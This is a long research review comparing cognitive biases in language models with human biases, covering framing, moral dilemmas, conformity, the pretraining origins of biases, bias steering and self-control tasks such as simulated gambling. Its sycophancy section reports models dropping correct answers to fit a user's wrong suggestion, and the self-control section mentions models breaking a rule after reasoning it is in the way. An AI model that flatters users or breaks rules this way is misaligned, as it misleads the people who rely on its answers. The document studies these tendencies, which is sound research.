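Someone may reasonably prefer either the certain $1,500 or the gamble, but expected utility theory rules out preferring one in the first lottery and the other in the second, because the lotteries differ only in whether the outcomes are described as gains or losses.

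GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro each made the same switch as people in all 100 runs. The next table gives the percentage of human-like answers to all six of Bini and colleagues' preference questions.

| Question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired lotteries | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Loss aversion | 0 | 66 | 88 | 0 |
| Misweighting of small probabilities | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
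| Narrow framing (judging a choice in isolation) | 81 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Ambiguity aversion | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Steeper discounting of near delays than distant ones | 0 | 100 | 100 | 93 |

Llama 3 70B's lottery choices look like a rational exception, but a preference for the letter B would also explain them. In both lotteries the gamble was option A and the certain sum was option B, and Llama chose B both times. The three human-like results can't come from a preference for one letter, because they required choosing B in the first lottery and A in the second.

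All four models always showed ambiguity aversion, which is a dislike of unknown odds. In Daniel Ellsberg's classic example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn than the second, whether they are betting on red or on black. If they are trying to win, preferring the first urn for red implies that they think red has less than a 50% chance in the second urn, and preferring it for black implies the same about black. These beliefs contradict each other because every ball is red or black, so the two chances must add up to 100%.

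Larger and newer models tended to give more human-like answers to these six questions, the opposite of the trend for beliefs. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one question, Claude 3 Haiku, a newer but small model, to three, and Claude 3 Opus to four. Across all the model families, newer large models were about 27 percentage points more likely than older ones to give the human-like answer. Large models were about 22 points more likely to do so than small ones, but with only six questions this difference was not statistically significant. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences is partly responsible for the trend.

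Bini and colleagues found further support in an investment task, but it is weaker than they suggest. A model saw 1,000 charts of share prices and decided how much to invest in each share. People invest more when the eye-catching days on a chart were good ones, and Bini and colleagues report that larger models depended more on this feature than smaller ones did. But adding up their regression figures shows less resemblance to people. Only Claude 3 Opus clearly invested more in such shares. GPT-4 showed almost no preference either way, and Gemini 1.5 Pro still invested less in them, though this tendency was weaker than in its smaller version.

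Attempts to correct the models had small or harmful effects. Telling them to act as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the share of rational answers by about four percentage points on preference questions and three on belief questions. Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with a warning to avoid those mistakes, lowered the share by about 29 points compared with the instruction alone on the three questions that test the theory in the summary. Describing the human pattern apparently made the models more likely to reproduce it.

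Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, argue that biases are often adaptations that work well in context rather than defects. For example, a doctor may describe a treatment by its survival rate or its death rate depending on what alternatives the patient has, so the wording can carry information. This is a fair point about conversations between doctors and patients, but it is less persuasive for the paired lotteries, where the question states every outcome and its probability.

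### Surveys of many biases at once

Other researchers have tested many biases or many models at once. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, wrote 30,000 tests covering 30 biases and gave them to 20 models. *The Bias is in the Details* covers only eight biases, but it tests 45 models and analyses over 2.8 million answers. Its models range from small open ones to GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7, so the newest date from early 2025. Psychologists helped to write its 220 template scenarios, and a program filled in details such as jobs and numbers to make 5,500 versions, which reduces the risk that models were repeating memorised answers.

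Between 17.8% and 57.3% of answers fitted a bias, depending on the model, and the rate also varied greatly between biases. Microsoft's Phi-4 avoided the biased answer in 99% of the scenarios on confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes), but in only 49% of those on overattribution (blaming someone's character for behaviour that circumstances might explain). Adding detail to the prompt reduced availability bias (judging things likely because they come easily to mind) by up to 14.9%, but made overattribution worse by up to 8.8%.

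Larger models showed less bias, but the size of the effect is unclear. According to the paper's abstract, bias fell in 39.5% of cases for models with more than 32 billion parameters (weights), which would mean no improvement in most cases. The introduction instead describes a reduction of up to 39.5%.

A more serious objection is that, if many of the test scenarios resemble the paper's examples, the scoring counts some reasonable answers as biased. The paper illustrates the bias it calls prospect theory with a choice between a certain 100 coins and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average (0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 50), and the paper counts taking the certain 100 as biased. But that choice is consistent with expected utility theory, which allows people to dislike risk. In another example, one of two people is an electrician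 and the other a therapist. One is wearing overalls, and guessing that the other is the therapist counts as bias. But if electricians wear overalls more often than therapists do, Bayes' law supports the guess.

The survey also compares models only with one another. A rate of 40% could be higher or lower than people's, so these figures cannot establish whether models show a human bias as strongly as people do or more strongly.

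### Moral dilemmas

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, in their first study they gave 22 realistic dilemmas to several models and to 285 people chosen to represent the US population. The paper came out in June 2025, so the models are at least that old.

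People often show omission bias, preferring a harm that comes from doing nothing to a similar or smaller one that comes from acting. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, language models showed this bias more strongly than people did. The models also tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased, a bias that people lacked. Both patterns reportedly held across different models, prompting methods and types of dilemma.

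Distinguishing omission bias from a lean towards answering "no" requires two versions of a question. If a model answers "no" to "Should I report my colleague?", it could have either bias. If it is then asked "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?", a model with omission bias will say "yes", while a model that leans towards "no" will say "no", reversing its advice. The lean towards "no" is easier to call an error than omission bias is, because the two answers contradict each other whatever moral theory is true.

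Whether omission bias is an error depends on the moral theory. It is an error if only the number of lives saved matters, but it may not be if killing is worse than letting die. Dentella and colleagues make a related point about a self-driving car that can hit three pedestrians by staying on course or one by turning. Neither choice is neutral, so removing a model's preference for inaction replaces one moral view with another. Cheung and colleagues' comparison does not depend on which view is right, because it shows only that models favour inaction more than people do.

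Sensitivity to wording also casts doubt on earlier moral comparisons. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 whom a self-driving car should spare. Like people, the models generally put humans before pets and favoured saving more lives, but their preferences appeared more uncompromising than people's. Those models are now outdated, and the method may also have been flawed. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral answers. They conclude that earlier findings on models' moral judgements do not hold.

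### Agreeing with the group and with the user

In the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, a participant had to say which of three lines matched a fourth. The answer was obvious, but the others in the room were working for Asch and often gave the same wrong answer before the participant spoke. Participants sometimes gave that answer too.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, adapted this for six current models: GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon. They first had each model fill the blank in ten sentences, 100 times per sentence, to see which words it normally used. In the sentence about the "______ destruction of the rainforest", for example, GPT-6 Luna most often wrote "relentless". Each model then chose between two candidate words and two fillers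 without seeing anyone else's answer. Finally, it chose again after reading that one, two, five or ten other participants had all picked the candidate it had chosen less often on its own.

The effect depended on how suitable the rival word was. When ten others agreed on the rival word, models chose it 49 percentage points more often if they sometimes used it anyway. The increase was 30 points for a word they had never used but that was close in meaning to their favourite, 24 points for one somewhat further in meaning, and zero for one with a quite different meaning. For words the models already used, the increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. On average, the effect grew with group size up to five and then hardly changed.

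Rajasekaran and Vasileiou call this conformity, but much of it could be sensible. Several words fit each blank, and when two are about equally good, the choices of ten other people are evidence about which is more natural. Asch's participants had no such reason to follow others, because they could see which line was right. The word with a different meaning is the closest match to Asch's plainly wrong line, and the models almost never moved towards it. The researchers did not give people the sentences, so it is unclear whether people would shift more or less than the models.

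Avena and colleagues used probability problems, which have correct answers, to test models for sycophancy, the tendency to fit an answer to what the user appears to believe. After each problem, they added a note in which the user suggested a wrong solution. When the note gave only a wrong answer, chosen to match the typical human error, accuracy fell by 11% relative to its earlier level. It fell by 7% when the note also included a faulty argument that the researchers had made up, and by 34% when the argument was one that another model had given in earlier tests.

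Every model lost accuracy, and writing out the reasoning gave no clear protection, although it had helped a good deal on the same kind of problem without the suggestion. A user who makes a typical human mistake can therefore bring the bias back into the answer of a model that would have avoided it alone. Anyone who consults a model to check their own judgement should probably ask before saying what they think. (Getting a model to produce forbidden content is a different matter, because there the pressure works against a trained refusal and not against a calculation.)

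### Absent, shared, amplified and peculiar to models

The evidence supports a rough sorting, with different degrees of confidence.

| Group | Biases | Main evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent or nearly so | Double conjunction and disjunction errors; chances of opposite outcomes that fail to add up to 100% | Imannezhad and colleagues, GPT-5 against 553 people | One model and one topic |
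| Reduced but present | Single conjunction and disjunction errors | The same study | Part of the gap may be human noise |
| Shared | Switching between caution and risk when gains become losses; ambiguity aversion | Bini and colleagues, models from 2023–24 | Old models, and one question for each bias |
| Amplified | Omission bias | Cheung and colleagues, against a US sample | Models from mid-2025 or earlier |
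| Peculiar to models | Leaning towards "no"; changing a moral answer when the option labels change | Cheung and colleagues; Oh and Demberg | Only the first has a direct human comparison |

The gambler's fallacy may belong in the first group, since none of the four large models in Bini and colleagues' study showed it. However, the question was a classic one, so its answer may have been in their training text. Anchoring does not fit any single row because the same four models differed. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro never showed it, Claude 3 Opus showed it in 57 of 100 runs, and Llama 3 70B showed it every time.

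Conformity and sycophancy are missing from the table because neither study included people. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's test would be easy to repeat with people, who could fill in the same ten sentences and then see the same invented majority.

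## Where the biases of models come from

People and language models may still differ in kind if they share a bias but not its cause. The cause also largely determines what will remove the bias.

### Saving effort and predicting text

One explanation of human bias starts from the cost of thinking. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, argue that because people have limited time and mental capacity, the most accurate way of thinking is often not the best one for them. A method of thinking is resource-rational if, among all the methods a human brain can carry out, it has the highest value of

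expected value of the result − expected cost of the time and effort

Suppose a careful method gets a question right 95% of the time and takes ten minutes, while a shortcut gets it right 80% of the time and takes one minute. If a right answer is worth $10 and each minute costs $0.50, the careful method is worth $9.50 − $5 = $4.50 and the shortcut $8 − $0.50 = $7.50. The shortcut is worth more, although it makes four times as many errors. If a right answer were worth $100, the careful method would be worth more, at $90 compared with $79.50.

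People don't do this sum before each decision. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution and learning have already given them good shortcuts for most situations. For example, someone who wants to win at least $5 and has seven gambles to choose from may take the second one they look at, because all its payoffs are above $5, and never check the other five. They may miss a better gamble, but they save the effort of comparing. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how closely people fit the theory, and they cite a study in which people gathered more evidence than the best strategy required.

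A language model could get the same bias simply by learning to predict what people write. In pretraining, the penalty for each prediction is −ln(q), where q is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose 85% of the texts that pose a certain question continue with a wrong answer and 15% with the right one. A model that predicts those proportions has an average penalty of

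−0.85 × ln(0.85) − 0.15 × ln(0.15) ≈ 0.42

A model that gives the right answer a 99% chance has an average penalty of about 3.92. Pretraining therefore pushes a model towards the error wherever most writers make it. Training rewards the model for reproducing the error, which, according to Lieder and Griffiths, is a side effect of saving effort in people.

The two explanations can overlap. Lieder and Griffiths took their basic idea from AI research on programs that run on limited hardware, and a language model also has limits. It might learn its own shortcut because an exact method needs more computation than it can do for each token. Some biases may also come from a model's design. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) points to causal masking, which lets each token draw only on the tokens before it and can make the order of the options affect the answer, whatever the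 training text contains.

### Separating the stages of training

If models get their biases from human text, the biases should come mainly from pretraining. Early evidence seemed to point to post-training instead. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) tested models from the GPT-3, Mistral and T5 families for three human biases, including belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument valid because its conclusion is believable. The biases were stronger in instruction-tuned models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

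That comparison cannot show whether instruction tuning creates a bias or brings out one already present from pretraining. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) designed an experiment to distinguish the two. They used two models with public training data, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the instruction data originally used to tune each. OLMo's set, Tulu-2, consists of conversations between users and assistants. T5's set, Flan, contains more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format.

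They first checked how much of a model's bias is due to chance. Instruction tuning involves randomness, for instance in the order of the examples, so they tuned each model three times on its own data with different random seeds. They measured 32 biases by comparing answers to a neutral prompt with answers to one containing a trigger. To test anchoring, for example, they asked what share of a budget to allocate, either directly or after asking whether the share would be more than 74%. Scores ran from −1 to 1, and a positive score meant a bias in the same direction as people's.

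The scores varied somewhat from seed to seed. Their averages over the three seeds correlated with the scores of the original developers' tuned versions at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Itzhak and colleagues treat this as good agreement, but the averages account for only about a quarter to a third of the variation in the original scores.

They then swapped the instruction data, tuning OLMo on Flan and T5 on Tulu-2. Training each of the four combinations with three seeds gave them 12 models. They treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured the distances between the points. Models tuned on the same instruction data should lie close together if that data caused the biases, while models with the same pretraining should lie close together if pretraining caused them.

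| How the models were grouped | Average distance within a group | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| By instruction data | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| At random | 1.25 | 1.27 |

Pretraining affected the models' biases more than instruction data did. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned on Tulu-2 or on a third dataset, ShareGPT. But models with different pretraining were only about 12% further apart in their biases than models with the same pretraining.

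The experiment also does not establish that human text was the source of the biases. OLMo and T5 differ in design and size as well as in training text, so "pretraining" here covers everything about the starting model. The replication with Llama 2 and Mistral reduces this problem, because those models are more alike in design and about equal in size.

The belief-bias scores suggest how the 2023 and 2025 findings can both hold. On valid arguments, both pretrained models scored close to zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). After their original instruction tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the instruction data, most versions of OLMo stayed negative and most versions of T5 stayed positive. The bias appeared after tuning, and the pretrained model largely determined its direction. Itzhak and colleagues call the tendency in the pretrained models a latent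 bias, but its existence is a hypothesis, because those models did not show it in their answers.

More recent work supports a similar division. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studied why models abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. In most of the models tested, four types of hint worked largely through the same few attention heads, which are components that carry information from one part of a text to another. These heads already had this role in pretrained models. Tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a hint, was enough to activate them in chat. The final stage of reinforcement learning nearly always made hints more effective.

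Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, followed one model, OLMo-3-7B, through every stage of its training. They studied a simpler kind of bias, giving the same answer repeatedly when many would do. After instruction tuning, the model named the monarch every time they asked for a random popular butterfly. It still did so in 93% of cases when they put the question in everyday settings, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They call a preference deep if it survives such changes. When they asked for a random number, the model chose 42 in 73% of cases but in only 13% in the everyday settings, so they call that preference shallow.

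During post-training, the share of questions with a deep bias rose only from 9.8% to 12.6%, while the share with a shallow bias rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. A fixation on monarch butterflies isn't a classic cognitive bias, so these figures may not apply to anchoring or loss aversion. But they show how one researcher can trace biases to pretraining and another to post-training, depending on whether their tests check that a bias survives rewording.

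A bias that first appears in post-training may have started in pretraining. Developers often use a reward model, itself built from a pretrained language model, to score answers during preference training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models keep value biases from their own pretraining, and that these biases then influence the model they help to train.

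### Copying choices that reveal no preference

Yechiam and Tarabeih studied how GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 get from descriptions of human behaviour to their own choices, which knowing the stage at which a bias appears does not explain. They used two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas. They told the models that the two had exactly the same value, and that people preferred 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas, and so on.

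Choosing 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas shows only that people value a Tana at no more than about 1.09 Tenits (12/11). People who value the currencies equally would make the same choice, so it is not evidence that people like Tenits better.

The models then chose between a lottery, which paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal chances, and a guaranteed sum in one currency. They took the guaranteed sum more often when it was in the currency that people had chosen, and the preference reversed when the researchers swapped the names. In every session, GPT-4o wrote as if people's choices were a sign that they preferred that currency. The effect was about as strong as in another experiment where people supposedly chose 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas, a choice that would reveal a real preference.

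The models copied people less often when copying lowered the expected winnings. In the experiment with the real preference, they followed people's taste in 37.5% of sessions when the certain sum was 10, the same as the lottery's value. They did so in 17.0% of sessions when the certain sum was 5 and following people's taste halved the expected winnings. Copying weakened in the same way in the 12-over-11 experiment. The models were evidently sensitive to expected value as well as to what people had done.

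The prompt may have encouraged the mistake by introducing the figures with the statement that people "tend to treat them differently". A human reader might also take this to mean that people like one currency better. Yechiam and Tarabeih did not give people the task, so their results show that the models reasoned badly but don't show whether people would have reasoned better.

In their next experiments, Yechiam and Tarabeih studied loss aversion. They offered the models coin tosses that could win $6 or lose varying amounts, and estimated how heavily each model weighed losses relative to gains. A weight of 1 means no loss aversion. If a model accepts a possible loss of $4 but refuses one of $5, for example, its weight lies between 6/5 and 6/4, and they took the midpoint, 1.35.

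GPT-4o had a loss-aversion weight of 1.09 when given nothing else to read. Its weight was 1.79 after it read the abstract of the meta-analysis that put the human figure at 1.96, and 1.04 after it read the abstract of the reanalysis that found almost no loss aversion. Qwen's weights shifted in the same directions but much less, to 1.17 and 1.05. With the full papers, GPT-4o's weights were 1.52 and 1.08. Because the first meta-analysis describes loss aversion as a bias, Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that research on human errors can make models more likely to commit them.

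This conclusion may be too strong, because the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided. A model could reasonably have taken that as a request to choose as the people in the paper would. Bini and colleagues' result is harder to explain this way, since their summary of human errors made models less rational even though it came with a warning to avoid those errors.

The reliability of the human evidence also made little difference to the models. Yechiam and Tarabeih told the models about an invented experiment in which people were either loss averse or the opposite, and the models followed its results to about the same extent whether it had 10,583 participants or 43. The effect of cost was less clear here. GPT-4o copied people more when the possible loss was $5, so that refusing the bet gave up a little expected value, than when it was $6 and refusing cost nothing.

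These experiments all changed the model's prompt but not its training. They make it plausible that a model also copies biases from the many descriptions of human behaviour in its training text, but they do not test that directly.

### Looking for biases inside a model

If a bias has a definite location inside a model, developers might be able to remove it there. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tried this with Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that differed in their advice. One might say that similar past cases are a reliable guide to the future, and the other that they are not. The average difference between the activations for the two versions gave them a direction, v, which they took to represent the bias. While the model answered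 new questions, they subtracted a multiple of it:

new activations = h − αv

where h is the original activations and α sets the strength of the correction. They also trained a simple classifier to tell from the activations which version of a prompt the model had read, and it was right 97.8% of the time.

The classifier's accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. In Huang and colleagues' first attempt, only one prompt in each pair contained advice, and they realised that the classifier was detecting whether a prompt contained advice, not the bias. In the improved version, the two prompts give opposite advice, so the classifier may still be detecting what the model was told rather than whether it will give a biased answer.

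The corrections reduced the share of biased answers by 26–32%. However, random directions also reduced bias, and the learned directions did better by only 1.6%. A direction learned from one family of biases worked almost as well on the others. Much of the improvement may therefore come from disturbing the model's usual processing rather than from removing anything specific to a bias.

The loss of general ability from correcting biases depended on the model. Llama lost less than one percentage point on average across 25 tests. Qwen lost about a point or less when the researchers corrected social biases or a preference for the first option listed, but 19 points when they corrected biases of judgement such as anchoring. Simple written warnings worked well against the preference for the first option but made biases of judgement slightly worse. Biases of judgement were thus the hardest to correct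 by either method.

### Whether models amplify what they inherit

Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that models reproduce human biases and make them worse. They cite research from before chatbots in which programs that learned word meanings from large bodies of text also picked up human associations about social groups. Today's models often deny such associations when asked directly. Yet when several widely used models were given the same content in African American English and in Standard American English, they were more likely to match speakers of African American English with low-status jobs, to convict them and to sentence them to death.

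They reject the claim that models merely mirror their training text, citing many studies that find stronger biases in models than in people or in the text. They also cite biases with no obvious human source, including a preference for text written by language models and biases towards invented social groups that no one could have written about. They add that people who work with a biased model tend to adopt its preferences. In one hiring experiment, people followed a moderately biased system's racial preferences almost exactly and resisted only when the bias was extreme. If such decisions end up in new training text, the next model could learn a stronger version of the bias.

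The evidence that models add something of their own is persuasive, but sampling alone can make a model's answers look far more biased than its training text, even if the model has learned nothing that the text did not contain. Suppose 60% of writers lean one way on a question and 40% the other, and a model learns those proportions exactly. At a sampling temperature of 0.5, it will lean with the majority 69% of the time, and near temperature zero it will do so almost always.

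Marin-Llobet and colleagues also say that many biases are growing with each generation of models. This may be true of the covert social biases they emphasise, but not of all cognitive biases. In Bini and colleagues' tests, newer models made fewer errors about probability, while their preferences became more human-like.

### Whether a copied bias is the same in kind

A model can inherit a bias from human text without inheriting what causes it in people. The copied bias may serve a different function and respond to different remedies. For example, an actor who limps while playing an injured man will change his walk if the director asks him to, but not if he takes painkillers.

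Errors that save people effort do seem to serve a different function in models. When a model answers a given question with a single word, it does the same amount of computation whether or not the word is biased, so a biased answer saves no computation when the model gives it. A shortcut might still have been useful during training, when the model had to fit many patterns into a limited number of weights, but none of these experiments tests this.

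In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested whether more reasoning reduces models' biases, as would be expected if they came from saving effort. The study gave seven models from four developers 30 management decisions covering six biases. Models that reasoned before answering were no less biased than closely matched models that did not, and bias did not reliably fall as a model reasoned for longer. In the clearest case, the size of Claude Haiku 4.5's biases hardly changed when it went from no reasoning to an average of about 600 tokens.

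Kraishan used only five questions for each bias, and most of the models reasoned fairly briefly. He did not test people, so his results cannot show that extra time would have helped people with these questions. How much written reasoning helps models probably depends on the problem. It helped a good deal with Avena and colleagues' counterintuitive probability problems, where a model can calculate the answer, but Kraishan's questions asked for judgements.

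Kraishan's results also count against simple copying of human biases as a full explanation. Anchoring was the only bias that went in the same direction as in people. In framing, people's choices depend on whether the wording stresses gains or losses. The wording also affected the models' choices, but in the opposite direction. Kraishan suggests that post-training may have overcorrected a human tendency, though he has not tested this.

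At least one remedy for human bias also works on models. People often choose more sensibly when they consider several similar decisions together. When Yechiam and Tarabeih had GPT-4o answer all the coin-toss questions at once, it reproduced human loss aversion only where gains and losses were equal, so turning down the bet did not reduce the expected payoff. This is weak evidence that the bias has the same cause in people and models, since seeing the whole list may just have made the arithmetic easier to apply.

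Huang and colleagues state that the mechanisms in models differ fundamentally from human shortcuts, which evolution and limited resources have shaped. Their claim is plausible for errors like the one in the Linda problem. It is less convincing for stereotypes, because nobody is born believing that speakers of a certain dialect belong in low-status jobs. People learn such associations largely from what others say and write, as models do. These biases may therefore have much the same origin in people and models.

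## Self-control: holding back, waiting and acting on one's own standard

Language models avoid some human lapses of self-control, but some gamble away their money in games they could leave, and some break a rule after writing in their reasoning that the rule is in the way. Self-control is where we would most expect models to do better than people, because people usually blame their lapses on hunger, tiredness or craving, and nobody has shown that a language model has any of these.

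### Holding back a habitual response

The Stroop task is hard for people because reading is automatic. Someone who sees "red" in blue ink reads the word before they can name the colour. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) a written version with a colour label in place of the ink. They compared the models' accuracy with existing results from 521 people.

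| | Word and colour match | Word and colour conflict |
|---|---|---|
| People | 97.6% | 92.5% |
| Models | 92.6% | 55.5% |

Most of the models' errors on conflict trials were the kind people make, which is to answer with the word itself. The models did this in 37.6% of conflict trials, compared with 4.2% for people.

These averages give a model with 0.4 billion parameters as much weight as one with 141 billion. Across all 54 models, conflict reduced accuracy by 32 percentage points more than it did in people. For the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the difference was about 4 points, and three of the nine lost more accuracy than people did. Nine models are too few to show whether large models are better or worse than people at this task, since the plausible range is from 3 points better to 14 points worse.

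The cause of the errors probably differs too. In people, a highly practised skill (reading) interferes with a less practised one (naming colours). A model given the written version reads both the word and the colour label, so neither has the advantage of more practice. Small models may fail to track which of the two words the question is about.

In a go/no-go task, people press a key when they see one colour and hold back when they see any other. They wrongly pressed in 21.4% of the trials where they should have held back. The 54 models averaged 25.4%, which is not reliably different, and the nine large models never made this error. Their perfect score may not reflect inhibition, because people have to respond quickly and frequent pressing becomes a habit, while the models' written task had no deadline.

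In the flanker task, participants respond to the middle symbol in a row and ignore its neighbours. Among the 18 models that did better than chance when all the symbols agreed, misleading neighbours raised the error rate by about 32 points more than in people. Across all 54 models, the average effect was about the same as in people, but only because many of the models could not do the task even when the symbols agreed, and misleading neighbours cannot make a model that is already guessing do worse.

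De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, found a similar weakness in six open models from 2024, using a version of the task with letters. The models had to answer "A" if the middle letter was X or C, and "L" if it was B or V. In BBCBB, for example, the correct answer is "A", but the neighbours point to "L". The models were nearly perfect when the neighbours pointed to the correct answer, but only about 40–60% accurate when they did not. People usually get 93–96%. The researchers note that the models may have had trouble finding the middle of the string, which would be a failure of counting rather than inhibition.

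The same six models could repeat a list of 50 digits almost without error, while an average person manages seven. But they did badly at card sorting, where the player must work out a hidden rule from feedback and the rule changes several times without notice. The models got 27–44% right, compared with about 70–80% for people, and were still using the old rule in 31–50% of their answers.

However, some language models do well at card sorting. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a card-sorting task to GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and most of them did better than the 120 people who took it. Two of these models reason before they answer. De Langis and colleagues excluded such models to keep the comparison fair, because people under time pressure can't think the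 problem through. Only three of the 54 models in Hou and colleagues' study reasoned first, and none was a closed commercial model. Hou and colleagues also did not give their written versions to people. Poor inhibition is therefore well documented in small models that answer at once, but these studies do not establish it for the strongest current models.

### Waiting for a larger reward

In the delay-discounting formula, V = A / (1 + kD), a higher k means more impatience. Take a choice between $40 today and $55 in 117 days. For someone whose k is 0.001 per day, the later sum is worth

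55 / (1 + 0.001 × 117) ≈ $49

and they should wait. If their k rose to 0.0028, the $55 would be worth about $41 and they would only just wait. At 0.0126 it would be worth about $22, and they would take the $40.

Ozer and Nti measured those increases, of 2.8 and 12.6 times, by giving the Kirby questionnaire to seven recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model answered all 27 questions 30 times in each condition. The order of the questions varied, and half the runs used unfamiliar amounts of money in case a model had memorised the original ones. With no mention of pressure, all seven models were patient, with a typical k between 0.0003 and 0.006.

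Ozer and Nti then told the models to imagine being under pressure. When this wording appeared at the start of a new conversation, k rose 2.8-fold on average, though it did not change for GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 or Claude Sonnet 5.5. When the same wording came after the model had already answered the questionnaire once, k rose 12.6-fold. A third version, which described repeated failure and criticism without using the word "pressure", raised k only 1.4-fold, and this effect disappeared when the researchers removed runs in which a model had answered every question with the same letter.

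If the idea of pressure made a model impatient, it should do so wherever it appears in the conversation. Ozer and Nti conclude that most of the effect came from repeating the questions, which a model treats as a request for different answers. In one run of their pilot study, Qwen first chose the later reward on all 27 questions and explained that an AI has no financial needs. After the follow-up, it chose the immediate reward on 21 of them.

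The discount rate k depends on the conversation in language models, whereas in people it is stable enough over a year for psychologists to treat it as a trait. Ozer and Nti did not give people the same sequence of questions, however, so this contrast does not establish a difference in kind. Participants in experiments also try to work out what the experimenter wants, and a person told to answer again as if under pressure might well do so.

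The models' initial patience is also weak evidence of self-control. They received no money, so choosing the larger sum meant only picking the larger number. Self-control requires a competing response to resist, and there was no obvious one until the follow-up introduced it.

### Knowing when to stop

Gambling is a clearer test, because a player who keeps betting in a losing game ends up with nothing. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six models $100 each and a simulated slot machine. Every bet had a 30% chance of paying back three times the stake, so each dollar bet returned 90 cents on average. A model could bet or stop in every round, and a player who wants to make money should not bet at all. In half the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model chose any amount from $5 to $100. Each model played 1,600 games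 of each type, under 32 prompts.

| Model | Bankrupt with fixed bets | Bankrupt with freely chosen bets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% |

Larger bets can empty an account faster, so this comparison alone does not show that the freedom to choose bets led to more bankruptcies. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a second test on three of the models, with the fixed bet set at the most a free player could stake. Free players still went bankrupt more often at all four maximums, by 7 to 45 percentage points. They placed smaller bets but kept playing, and every extra round of a losing game costs money on average.

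The researchers then gave Llama 3.1 8B one additional freedom at a time.

| Betting rule | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| Experimenters set a $70 stake | 2% |
| Model picks a stake once, up to $70 | 5% |
| Model picks a new stake each round, up to $70 | 85% |
| Model picks a new stake each round, up to its whole balance | 80% |

Almost all the harm occurred when players could choose again after seeing the result. Lee and colleagues connect this with loss chasing, in which gamblers take larger risks to win back what they have lost. After a single loss, players who could vary their bets raised their bet as a share of their remaining money by 58% on average. Part of this rise is automatic, since an unchanged bet is a larger share of a smaller balance, but the share rose by only 10% when bets were fixed.

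The difference in results between the betting rules may overstate the effect of loss chasing. A player who loses a fixed $70 stake has $30 left, and faces a different decision from one who has lost $15 and has $85 left. In a repeat of the comparison, Llama also declined to bet at all in 44 of the 100 games with a fixed stake, so some of its restraint came from refusing to start rather than from being able to stop.

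Self-set goals did not help either. In a separate investment game, models could stop each round or take one of three gambles that all lost money on average. Telling models to set their own target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to about 36%. Models given this instruction raised their target during play in nearly half of their games, or in 25% to 37% when only explicitly stated targets were counted.

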